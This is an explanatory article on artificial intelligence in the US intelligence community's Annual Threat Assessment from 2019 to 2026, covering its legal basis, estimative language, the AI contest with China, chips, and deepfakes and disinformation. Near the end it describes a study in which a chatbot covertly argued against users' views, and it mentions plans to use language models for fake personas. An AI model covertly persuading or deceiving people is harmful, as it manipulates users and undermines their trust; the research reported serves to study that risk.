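# Artificial intelligence in the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment, 2019 to 2026

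## What the Annual Threat Assessment is and where AI appears in it

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is the US intelligence community's yearly unclassified report on what it regards as the most serious threats to the country. The intelligence community (IC) consists of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, parts of the FBI and the government's other intelligence bodies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates these agencies, submits the report to Congress and usually presents it at open hearings in the Senate and the House. Up to 2019 its title was the Worldwide Threat Assessment.

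Artificial intelligence takes up little of the Annual Threat Assessment. Recent editions are 30 to 40 pages long and cover subjects from fentanyl to nuclear weapons. In each of the last three, the main passage on AI fills about a page at most. Since 2019, the agencies have presented AI as an area of competition with China, a tool of disinformation and repression, and an aid to cyber, biological and military attack.

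### Who writes it, and under what law

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), drafts the Annual Threat Assessment. According to the foreword to the 2024 edition, the council's officers work closely with analysts across the agencies (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024). The 2025 foreword also credits the wider government and "foreign and external partners and experts" (ODNI, 2025). The 2026 edition still credits the wider government but omits the foreign and external contributors (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), though this may be only a change in wording.

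The agencies coordinate the text before publication, so it normally expresses a common position, but it can also record disagreement. On the origin of COVID-19, for instance, the 2024 edition says that the NIC and four agencies judged natural exposure more likely, the FBI and the Department of Energy judged a laboratory incident more likely, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. The AI passages of 2024, 2025 and 2026 record no disagreement, either because the agencies agreed about AI or because the public text left out their differences.

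The legal basis is Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, signed on December 27, 2020. It is now section 3043b of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. By the first Monday of February each year, the Director must send a report on worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex allowed only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must testify about the report in an open hearing, along with any other agency heads the committees choose in consultation with the Director. A closed session may follow for anything not covered in the open one. The two intelligence committees' joint explanation of the act, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2020), adds that a request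 from a single committee is enough to require testimony.

Congress did not prescribe a list of subjects for the assessment, and Section 617 does not require the Director to cover AI or to cover it the same way each year.

Before 2021, the public assessment was a matter of custom. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021), the committee had held an open threats hearing every year since 1994 except 1999. Director Dan Coats was the lead witness at the hearing on January 29, 2019, appearing with the heads of five other agencies. Their testimony angered President Trump. A year later, according to one source cited in CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020), officials from the Director's office quietly asked both intelligence committees not to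 hold public hearings on the new assessment. TIME also reported an effort to block the release of the written assessment. In July 2020, the new Director, John Ratcliffe, offered a hearing with open and closed parts in a letter made public by Singman's *DNI Ratcliffe offers to deliver threat assessment to Congress* (2020). The hearing never took place, which the Senate committee blamed on scheduling conflicts, repeated claims that witnesses were unavailable, and "an apparent general reluctance" among officials to discuss threats in public.

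That gap probably prompted the law, though this is an inference, because the committees did not give it as their reason. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *House Report 116-565* (2020) lists the annual briefing in its opening among measures on non-traditional threats such as climate change and pandemics, and the joint explanation describes the duty without giving a motive. But Congress passed the provision in the same year that the hearing failed, and it required an unclassified report and open testimony, the two things that Congress and the public had gone without.

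The section has no end date in the official text that the Government Publishing Office issued in April 2026, so the duty to report lasts until Congress repeals it. The next report is therefore due on February 1, 2027. Directors have not kept strictly to the deadline. The agencies were still taking in information for the 2025 and 2026 editions in mid-March, about six weeks after the deadline.

### The editions since 2019

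The date on an edition's cover can differ from the date of its public release. The 2021 edition is dated April 9 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2021), but Director Avril Haines released it to Congress on April 13 (Intelligence Community News, 2021). The Director's office lists March 8 on its pages for both the 2022 and 2023 editions (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2022, 2023). The 2024 cover is dated February 5, the legal deadline, but the public release came with the Senate hearing in March.

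| Edition | Release | Director |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 29, 2019 | Dan Coats |
| 2020 | no public edition | – |
| 2021 | April 13, 2021 | Avril Haines |
| 2022 | March 8, 2022 | Avril Haines |
| 2023 | March 8, 2023 | Avril Haines |
| 2024 | March 11, 2024 | Avril Haines |
| 2025 | March 25, 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard |
| 2026 | March 2026 | Tulsi Gabbard |

### How to read it

Each of the last three editions focuses on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year." Some judgments cover a longer period, such as the one that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but dangers expected sooner have a stronger claim to space. Each edition also gives its information cutoff date: January 22 in 2024, March 18 in 2025 and March 14 in 2026. By December 2026, the newest evidence behind the current edition was almost nine months old, which matters more for AI than for most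 of the subjects it covers.

The agencies' task is foreign intelligence, and the threats in the report come mainly from foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. A risk that begins with an American company's AI model does not clearly fit there. The closest to an exception is one sentence in the 2026 assessment on the need for humans to keep control of the machines.

Analysts also use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, known as estimative language. The scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Director's standards for analysis, issued in 2015. "Probably" and "likely" both mean a chance of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. The 2025 edition uses these words without printing the percentages, so a reader who does not know the scale can miss how far apart they are. In that edition, the agencies wrote that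 China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power, and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, "probably" plans to use large language models, the AI systems that produce text, for deception. On the official scale, the first judgment has a 1 to 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the second has a 20 to 45 percent chance.

Words such as "may," "could" and "has the potential to" are not on the scale and have no assigned probability. Much of what the agencies have written about AI and weapons relies on these words. The AI subsection of the 2026 edition does not use "probably" or "almost certainly." Its statements are either flat assertions or remarks about potential. The flat wording may reflect greater confidence or just a more general style, and readers cannot tell which. The directive also provides for a separate statement of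 confidence (low, moderate or high) based on the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, but none of the three AI passages includes one.

The AI passages also do not show their evidence. On its website, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes the report as an unclassified summary of its evaluation, and a summary of secret work cannot show much of the reasoning behind it. Other parts of the report sometimes name a public source, such as the peace research institute in Oslo that supplied the 2026 figures on armed conflict. The AI passages name none, even where the 2024 report quotes Chinese researchers on drug discovery. Outsiders can compare the judgments with public evidence but cannot check how the agencies reached them.

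Gaps in the report are harder to interpret than statements. In 2024 the agencies warned that the report was "not an exhaustive assessment of all global challenges" and that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. The 2025 and 2026 introductions omit the second warning, though neither presents the order as a ranking. When a subject is missing, a reader may conclude that the Director's office did not put it among that year's public priorities, but not that the agencies think the danger is small, have stopped studying it, or left it out of the classified version. For example, the 2024 and 2026 editions each discuss AI in a general technology section. The 2025 edition has no such section and covers AI only in the chapters on China and Russia, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the agencies saw no wider danger in the technology that year. The same caution applies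 to the absence of passages on AI and disinformation from the 2026 edition.

The Assessment's topics change from one administration to the next, partly for political reasons, since the President appoints the Director. Environmental change had its own section in 2024 under President Biden and none in 2025 under President Trump. The 2026 foreword credits border enforcement to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border," which is closer to campaign language than to an intelligence estimate. Political influence does not make the technical judgments wrong, but it does make a change in emphasis between two editions weak evidence that the threat has changed.

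### Did AI become more prominent in 2026?

Several editions before 2026 had a dedicated technology section. The 2019 assessment had a chapter on "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies and Threats to Economic Competitiveness," and the 2021 edition had a section on "Emerging Technology." The 2024 edition had a section of about 400 words titled "Disruptive Technology," half of it on AI and the rest mostly on biotechnology and stealth materials. Press coverage of the 2026 edition presented AI as far more prominent than before, and the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), a British research group, mistakenly called it the first edition with a dedicated technology section.

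The claim about prominence is partly right, depending on what one counts. The table gives approximate word counts for the three latest editions. The total includes the main passage and every sentence elsewhere that mentions AI.

| Edition | Where the main AI passage stands | Main passage | Sentences elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Disruptive Technology," under "Transnational Issues" | 205 words | 11 | 480 words |
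| 2025 | "Technology," in the China chapter | 115 words | 9 | 380 words |
| 2026 | "AI," under "Technological Challenges" | 370 words | 4 | 490 words |

The main passage on AI in the 2026 assessment is more than three times as long as the one in 2025 and almost twice as long as the one in 2024. But the 2024 assessment also discussed AI in its chapters on China and Russia and in a section on repression. Those passages covered Chinese military research, experiments with generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio, video or code) in influence campaigns, and Russia's possible use of the same tools. With them included, the 2024 and 2026 assessments have almost the same amount of text on AI. The 2026 assessment differs much more from the 2025 one, which had no separate heading for AI and split the subject between two countries.

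The 2026 edition moved the material on AI closer to the front. Its "Technological Challenges" chapter, which has one subsection on AI and another on quantum computing, begins on page 12, directly after the chapter on threats to the American homeland. The earlier "Disruptive Technology" material began on page 30, after all the country chapters.

The framing of AI changed along with its position in the assessment. The 2024 passage opens with AI's "industrial age" and moves quickly to its dangers, including deepfakes (realistic but false audio, images or video), computer viruses and new chemical weapons, and then to what China and Russia are doing with the technology. The 2026 subsection opens by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", then discusses the advantages of American leadership, the uses of AI in war and intelligence analysis, and the importance of advanced chips.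 China is the only rival it names, whereas Russia was the subject of two sentences in the 2024 passage and five in the 2025 edition.

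## AI as a contest with China

ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) described a "global race" to develop artificial intelligence but did not name the competitors. Its AI paragraph forecast that the race would speed up the arrival of highly capable systems built for particular tasks. In the introduction to the same chapter, the agencies warned that the US lead in science and technology overall was shrinking, but they made no separate judgment about AI. They also warned that advanced AI systems might interact in unexpected ways, with a risk of economic miscalculation or "battlefield surprise." *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019), from the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press, quoted the sentence about the race from the AI paragraph.

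### From a global race to a Chinese deadline

Two years later the agencies identified the rival as China. ODNI (2021) described US leadership in emerging technologies as "increasingly challenged, primarily by China," and wrote that China had "a goal of achieving leadership in various emerging technology fields by 2030." That date now comes up often in discussions of the AI contest, but here it covered several technologies, with AI listed beside biotechnology and advanced computing. The agencies singled out China because it had a well-funded strategy for acquiring technology as well as inventing it. They pointed to its policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which ties civilian research to the armed forces, and to a law that, by their account, obliges all Chinese entities to share technology with the security services. They also state in the foreword that the report leaves out adversaries' vulnerabilities,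 so it does not describe the obstacles to China's plans. The agencies' emphasis on China came through to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment* begins its answer about the top threat with "China, China, China."

In the 2023 edition, the agencies again called China the top threat to US technological competitiveness. The Naval War College scholar Andrew Erickson reproduced the China chapter at length in *ODNI's "Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community"* (Erickson (2023)). The chapter has only one sentence on AI, which says that China was "rapidly expanding and improving" its AI and data analysis, which could spread beyond domestic use. The edition covers information available up to January 18, 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which may explain the brevity. The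 agencies wrote much more about chips. They reported that China was building more new chip factories than any other country and was forecast to have 18 percent of world capacity in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2019. But most of the new plants would make older kinds of chip, because Western export controls had made the advanced ones hard to produce.

The 2024 assessment gave AI a higher place than before, though not the top one. It said China wanted to become a science and technology "superpower" and listed AI as one of five Chinese priorities, with energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. As evidence of state backing, it cited a Chinese state-owned enterprise's signal that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. A separate passage mentioned "potentially huge economic impacts for both winners and followers" but did not forecast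 which countries would be winners and which would be followers.

The 2025 edition described China's AI ambition more specifically than earlier editions had. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030." It also reported a boom in Chinese generative AI and "hundreds of billions of dollars" of government money for priority technologies. It did not name any Chinese model, even though DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, had startled American investors with its R1 model two months earlier.

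In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote, without giving a likelihood, that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030." The agencies also said the United States led in AI innovation and had a "first-mover advantage." Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the agencies as now treating AI in strategic and not just technical terms.

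### What the 2030 sentence claims

Both versions of the sentence describe what China wants, but neither gives the likelihood that China will achieve it. In the 2025 text, "almost certainly" applies only to the existence of a strategy, not to the likelihood that China will lead in AI by 2030. The agencies have not publicly given a separate judgment of the odds of success, though they could have done so in the same vocabulary.

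China's AI strategy was also public. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The agencies also give 2030 as the date. If the plan is their source, the missing "almost certainly" in 2026 matters little, because they would not need to estimate the probability that a published goal exists.

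The agencies' wording goes further than the plan's. The State Council's plan calls for China to be a *zhuyao* center of AI innovation by 2030, and *zhuyao* can mean either "the main" or "a major." If it means "a major," China could meet the target with the United States still ahead. The target also names no country to overtake, and its figures, more than 1 trillion yuan for AI itself and more than 10 trillion for related sectors, concern the size of industry. "Displace" is the agencies' interpretation. They may have secret evidence for it, or they may have inferred it from China's wider rivalry with the United States, but the public text offers no support for it.

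The two editions also use different terms for China's aim. An "influential" AI power might be one whose models the rest of the world uses, whose companies build other countries' data centers, or whose technical standards become the default. Influence could be measured by downloads, by market share outside China and the United States, or by the number of governments running public services on Chinese systems. A "leader" more naturally means the country with the best models, the most computing power or the strongest research. China could therefore become the more influential power without becoming the leader. The agencies have not explained why they changed the term or how they would measure either one, so two analysts could look at the same facts in 2030 and disagree about whether China had achieved its aim.

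### The obstacles that disappeared

The 2024 and 2025 editions described China's difficulty in making advanced chips. Chipmakers label chip generations in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips. In both years the agencies wrote that China had made progress at 7nm for phones and cryptocurrency mining but would struggle to produce good chips in large volumes without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for that process, which print the finest circuits, and export controls keep them out of China. The 2025 edition adds that Chinese researchers were exploring ways to reach 3nm with older equipment. It also puts China's share of world capacity for older logic chips, of 28nm and above, at 39.3 percent. Those chips run cars and household appliances but are of little use for training large AI models.

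Both editions also accused China of trying to advance faster through intellectual property theft, cyber operations and talent recruitment, alongside ordinary investment and scientific collaboration. The 2025 edition's evidence is thin, consisting of two figures that are not specific to AI. The first, "hundreds of gigabytes" of stolen intellectual property, measures volume rather than value. The second, that as many as 80 percent of US economic espionage cases involved Chinese entities, was "as of 2021," four years before publication.

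The 2026 AI passage contains none of this. It attributes China's progress to its large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and "burgeoning global partnerships," and stresses adoption of AI "at scale," at home and abroad. Chips appear only in general terms, as a technology that few regions can make and that the United States, China and others want to make themselves. A later chapter mentions that China is speeding up efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, but gives no estimate of its progress. The 2025 edition also had a box on China's domestic troubles, including slow growth and a shrinking labor force, but the 2026 chapter on China has no equivalent.

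The tone toward Beijing softened at the same time. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China sought "greater U.S. deference" to its interests and called it the actor most capable of threatening US interests globally. In October 2025 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and reached a trade truce. The 2026 edition cites the Busan agreement as proof that the two powers can cooperate where their interests overlap, and describes China as giving priority to "a productive, stable economic relationship." In December 2025 Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, so Washington was still debating whether Chinese firms could do without American chips when the agencies wrote the 2026 edition. That edition lists China's strengths in AI but includes almost nothing about its weaknesses. Diplomacy may have shaped this omission, or the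 agencies may have wanted a shorter and more general passage.

### Is it a race, and does calling it one help?

Many in Washington think the focus on technological rivalry is right, and some wanted it sooner. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its March 2021 final report that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Harrington (2023), a former CIA analyst, also endorsed the attention to China's technological advances, but objected that the assessment left out too much about China's domestic political problems, a complaint that fits the 2026 edition better than the one he reviewed.

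Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the belief in an AI race was more dangerous than falling behind, because it would push every country to deploy AI systems before making them safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he wrote that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that competition could still lead militaries to cut testing short and speed up combat beyond human control. His book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) still treats the United States and China as rivals, competing in data, computing power, talent and institutions.

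*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how a race could produce the effect he fears. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each chooses how much care to take. Less care means a better chance of winning but also a greater chance of disaster. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, but a team with a close rival cannot. The danger can grow when teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because teams in a close contest then know that it is close. An intelligence report that describes a capable rival provides this kind of information, and one that omits the rival's handicaps makes the contest look closer than it is.

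Defenders of the race framing can draw the opposite conclusion from the same model, that the United States should enlarge its lead to gain room for caution. This works only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety, and competing American companies have their own reasons not to. The competition would also continue if the agencies stopped mentioning it, since both governments fund it and plan for it. A stronger criticism of the 2026 text is that it asserts a "first-mover advantage" without explaining how long the advantage lasts. Being first is worth little if rivals can copy a new model's abilities within months, but it could be worth a great deal if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model.

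Other critics doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030. China could meet that target for use with models some way behind the best. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, and not necessarily those that invented them. Ding also thinks China has been weak at spreading technology in this way, so his theory does not predict a Chinese victory. But it does suggest that the 2026 assessment should have given more than one sentence to adoption "at scale."

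China's foreign ministry dismissed the 2025 assessment as biased and accused Washington of exaggerating a China threat in order to contain the country. In October 2023 China had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which upholds every country's right to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs. US agencies described it in 2024 as a bid for international support. China's position has some merit as an argument against export controls, but it fits poorly with China's own 2017 plan, which describes AI as a new focus of international competition.

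### The evidence of late 2026

American companies still make the best models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. The best Chinese models are some months behind, roughly as they have been in the past. The research group Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Public models also understate the gap, because the leading American laboratories are holding back stronger ones. China is ahead in open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. These matter more for influence than for the frontier, since a foreign company or ministry can build on them without permission from either government.

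The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 6, 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, and China may spread its capacity over more places. Even so, it points to the bottleneck that the agencies described in 2024 and 2025 but left out in 2026.

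Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which export controls on shipments did not cover. According to a November 2026 explanation by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19 now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*. Companies that oppose a rule have reason to exaggerate its effects, but the forecast implies that part of China's position has rested on American hardware. However, DeepSeek reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1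 Flash. Answering users' requests is easier than training a frontier model, though, and the report does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for both.

On this evidence, the agencies were right to call China the most capable competitor. No other country comes close to its combination of models, engineers and state money. The evidence gives less support to the idea that China is on course to take the lead by 2030, because it would have to close the gap in chips within four years or find a way to make that gap matter less.

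A fair test in 2030 would need measures chosen in advance. Leadership could be measured by whether a Chinese developer has held the top place on independent tests for a sustained period, such as a year, and whether China can train such a model on chips it makes itself. Influence would be better measured by whose models companies and governments use in countries aligned with neither the United States nor China. American systems could easily be the most capable while Chinese ones are the most widely used. China would then have achieved the influence that the agencies said in 2025 it was seeking, but not the leadership they said in 2026 it was seeking. By law, the first assessment after the 2030 deadline is due on February 3, 2031.

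## AI as a tool of disinformation and repression

In 2019, the agencies described a global AI race and judged that adversaries "probably" would use deepfakes or similar techniques to make convincing false images, audio and video for influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. They were more certain about influence campaigns in general, which foreign governments were already running. According to The Hill, the agencies wrote that adversaries "almost certainly" would use online influence operations to weaken democratic institutions and shape policy.

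### From deepfakes to surveillance, 2019 to 2023

Technological threats dominated the Senate hearing in January 2019, according to Nextgov's *AI, Deepfakes and the Other Tech Threats That Vex Intel Leaders* (2019). In the transcript (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2019), Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether the agencies could respond fast enough to a deepfake attack that shook public trust or the financial markets. Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats answered that the agencies needed restructuring to keep up with new technology, and pointed to a program called IC 2025. Sasse replied that the technology was now so easy to obtain that many non-state groups would be able to make deepfakes, and that the agencies should be planning for 2019, 2020 and 2021.

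Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, said good deepfakes need a lot of data to train the algorithm, so protecting data makes them harder to produce. He said detection depends on finding an anomaly, and that every deepfake had a flaw, "at least now they do." Kamala Harris, then a senator, asked whether the agencies had a written strategy against foreign influence on social media, as she had in February 2018. Coats said there was no single written strategy because the situation was too fluid.

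In a provision in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), Congress requires a report on how foreign governments use or could use deepfakes, including an assessment of China's and Russia's ability to make and detect them.

Over the next few years the agencies wrote less about fake video and more about how governments control their populations. In 2021 they warned that authoritarian governments would increasingly use digital tools to watch their citizens, censor them and manipulate what they read, and they called China the world leader in surveillance and censorship. The 2023 assessment had a section on "digital authoritarianism and malign influence." The Office of the Director of National Intelligence used "malign influence" to mean covert or deceptive efforts to sway opinion abroad. The assessment forecast that foreign states' misuse of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated,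 targeted, and complex" and would probably outpace efforts to protect digital freedoms.

The 2023 section treats repression at home and influence abroad as parts of one problem, since the same governments do both. It says governments would quickly learn to exploit automated surveillance and "identity resolution," which links scattered data to a single person. It puts the commercial spyware industry at $12 billion and notes that some democracies had used similar methods. It does not mention deepfakes or generative AI.

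### The election year of 2024

Of the last three editions, the 2024 assessment covers this theme most fully. In its technology section, the U.S. Intelligence Community listed "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" among the unintended consequences of AI. The agencies also wrote that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and was "developing the capability to fool experts." That would be a serious advance, because newsrooms and governments rely on experts to expose fakes that the public cannot spot.

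The agencies thought the most valuable targets might be people in war zones and unstable countries. This is plausible because a fake order or surrender announcement can cause harm before anyone checks it. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude and Ukrainians quickly dismissed it, but a version in which experts could find no flaws would be harder to counter during a battle.

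The agencies were more tentative about influence operations in the United States. The China chapter reported that Chinese influence operations were growing more sophisticated, "including experimenting with generative AI." It added that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm reportedly targeted candidates of both parties in the 2022 midterms, but did not say that those accounts used AI. The Russia chapter said only that Russian operatives "may" use generative AI to reach Western audiences. The report therefore presented Russian deepfakes as a fact in one chapter and generative AI in Russian influence campaigns as a possibility in another. The two statements are compatible if Russia was using the fakes mainly in and around Ukraine, but the agencies did not explain the difference.

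The agencies also judged it likely that governments would use generative AI for transnational repression, which means silencing critics who live abroad. They gave no examples, but a government might use a language model to sort through the messages of thousands of exiles or to impersonate a dissident's friend. They did report that at least 74 countries had contracted for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, but spyware is an older technology. Their claim that Chinese companies are world leaders in voice recognition, image recognition and mass surveillance was better supported. A government can be very good at using those systems, which identify real people, without being good at using generative models, which fabricate material.

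Officials gave more detail at the 2024 hearing, according to a 2026 Defense One article. Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said that generative AI would make it easier for states and groups with few resources to interfere in elections. William Burns, then the CIA director, described AI videos that hostile groups in the Arabian Peninsula had made to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine.

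### More detail in 2025

The 2025 edition, the first under Tulsi Gabbard, has no separate section on digital repression and mentions mass surveillance only as a field of Chinese AI. However, it is more specific about deception than earlier editions. It reports that in 2024 pro-China actors used AI-generated news anchors, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to stir up divisions over drug use, immigration and abortion. The previous year's edition had described Chinese experiments rather than operations.

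The agencies also wrote that China's armed forces "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate personas and support "attack networks." They judged that Beijing would probably feel emboldened to use malign influence more often, especially as AI helped it avoid detection. They expected Russia's influence activities to "almost certainly" become more sophisticated and more numerous, but did not tie that forecast to AI.

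Defense One wrote in its coverage of the 2026 report that the 2025 edition had noted Russian deepfakes without describing their intent or consequences. The agencies did not describe the consequences in 2025, but they did describe the intent, writing that Russia was making "highly-capable deepfakes" to spread misinformation, conduct malign influence operations and "stoke further fear." They also wrote that Moscow probably thinks trying to influence American elections is worthwhile whether or not it changes the result, because reinforcing doubt about the electoral system is one of its main aims.

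AI received little attention at that year's hearings. Senators spent much of their session on a story *The Atlantic* had published the day before, on March 24, 2025. It revealed that senior officials had discussed plans for strikes on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal, to which they had accidentally added the magazine's editor. Two of the witnesses, Gabbard and CIA Director John Ratcliffe, had been in the chat.

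### What the 2026 edition leaves out

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment mentions disinformation once, in a list of Russia's "gray zone" tools, meaning hostile acts short of war. The list also includes cyber attacks, manipulation of energy markets, military intimidation and sabotage, and does not mention AI. Malign influence had its own heading under both China and Russia in 2024 and 2025, but has none in 2026. The 2026 edition does not assess foreign interference in American elections, although it came out in a midterm year. It also does not mention the use of AI in the surveillance of citizens.

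The 2026 report does not warn of AI-generated falsehoods, although some press accounts said it did. The nearest passage says that generative AI can create "realistic video and audio" and that this has sparked global interest. In 2024 the agencies discussed this ability as a source of deepfakes, but in 2026 they present it as a creative one. The AI section mentions risks, chiefly from machines acting without enough human control. The terrorism section says that jihadist groups have turned to propaganda and short, sensational online content to recruit young people, but it does not mention AI, despite Burns's testimony two years earlier.

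Defense One found that AI's role in election interference and disinformation was also missing from the Senate hearing of March 18, 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran 18 days earlier, and the war took up much of the session. Senators pressed Gabbard on whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, and she answered that this was for the president to determine. Her example of the danger of AI was a case of extortion.

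### The dispute over the omission

Critics connect the omission to a wider retreat from work against disinformation. Defense One mentioned it alongside steps the Republican Party and the Trump administration had taken over the previous two years: pressing social media companies to end moderation, closing university monitoring programs and shutting a State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

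In August 2025, Gabbard announced that ODNI, which issues the assessment, would wind down its Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate unit and move the center's core functions elsewhere. The move was part of a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. ODNI had opened the center in 2022 under a mandate from Congress, and the center had brought together the agencies' work on foreign influence and led their public updates before the 2024 election. Gabbard called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, replied that the center was meant to fix redundancy, since responsibility for foreign influence was scattered across the government.

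Another dispute concerned the National Intelligence Council, which drafts the assessment. In April 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted the president's grounds for deporting alleged members without the usual hearings. Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked the analysts to rework an earlier version so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said it was ending the politicization of intelligence, while Democrats said it was punishing analysts for an unwelcome finding. These events gave analysts who saw them a reason to avoid subjects that the leadership disliked, even without an order, but they do not prove that anyone removed a passage on AI.

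The administration has a serious reply. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the agencies caution against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us" and call for setting priorities. An annual report that warns about everything is of little use to Congress. Countering foreign disinformation can also lead to judging what Americans say. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop had the marks of a Russian operation, and the laptop turned out to be real. Although the signers had left government, many Republicans concluded that such claims can be used against domestic political opponents. And if Moscow gains whenever Americans doubt their elections, as the agencies' own account of Russian motives implies, frequent official warnings about Moscow may help it by adding to that doubt.

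These are good reasons to keep the passage short and careful, but not to omit it. The foreword also says that the country should avoid "underrating those threats that do impinge on our freedom," and covert interference in an election is a more direct threat than many in the 2026 report, such as the strain that retirees put on European pension systems. The foreword also appeals to the president's National Security Strategy of late 2025, which aims to protect the country from dangers that include foreign propaganda and influence operations. In 2025, under the same president and Director, the agencies expected Russian influence activity to grow.

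### How much difference does AI make?

The omission would matter less if AI deception did not work. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a slow form of it on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

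Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is stronger evidence than a survey answer because people gave away real money.

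Together, the two studies suggest that a chatbot loses most of its persuasive power when it has to hide that it is arguing. This is reassuring about the risk that a foreign government will quietly bias an assistant used by millions of people. It is less reassuring about operatives who pose as American voters, because they hide who they are but can argue as openly as anyone else. The agencies reported in 2025 that China's military probably planned to imitate personas. The harder task for such operatives is to draw strangers into a long conversation, and neither study's result can show whether they would succeed.

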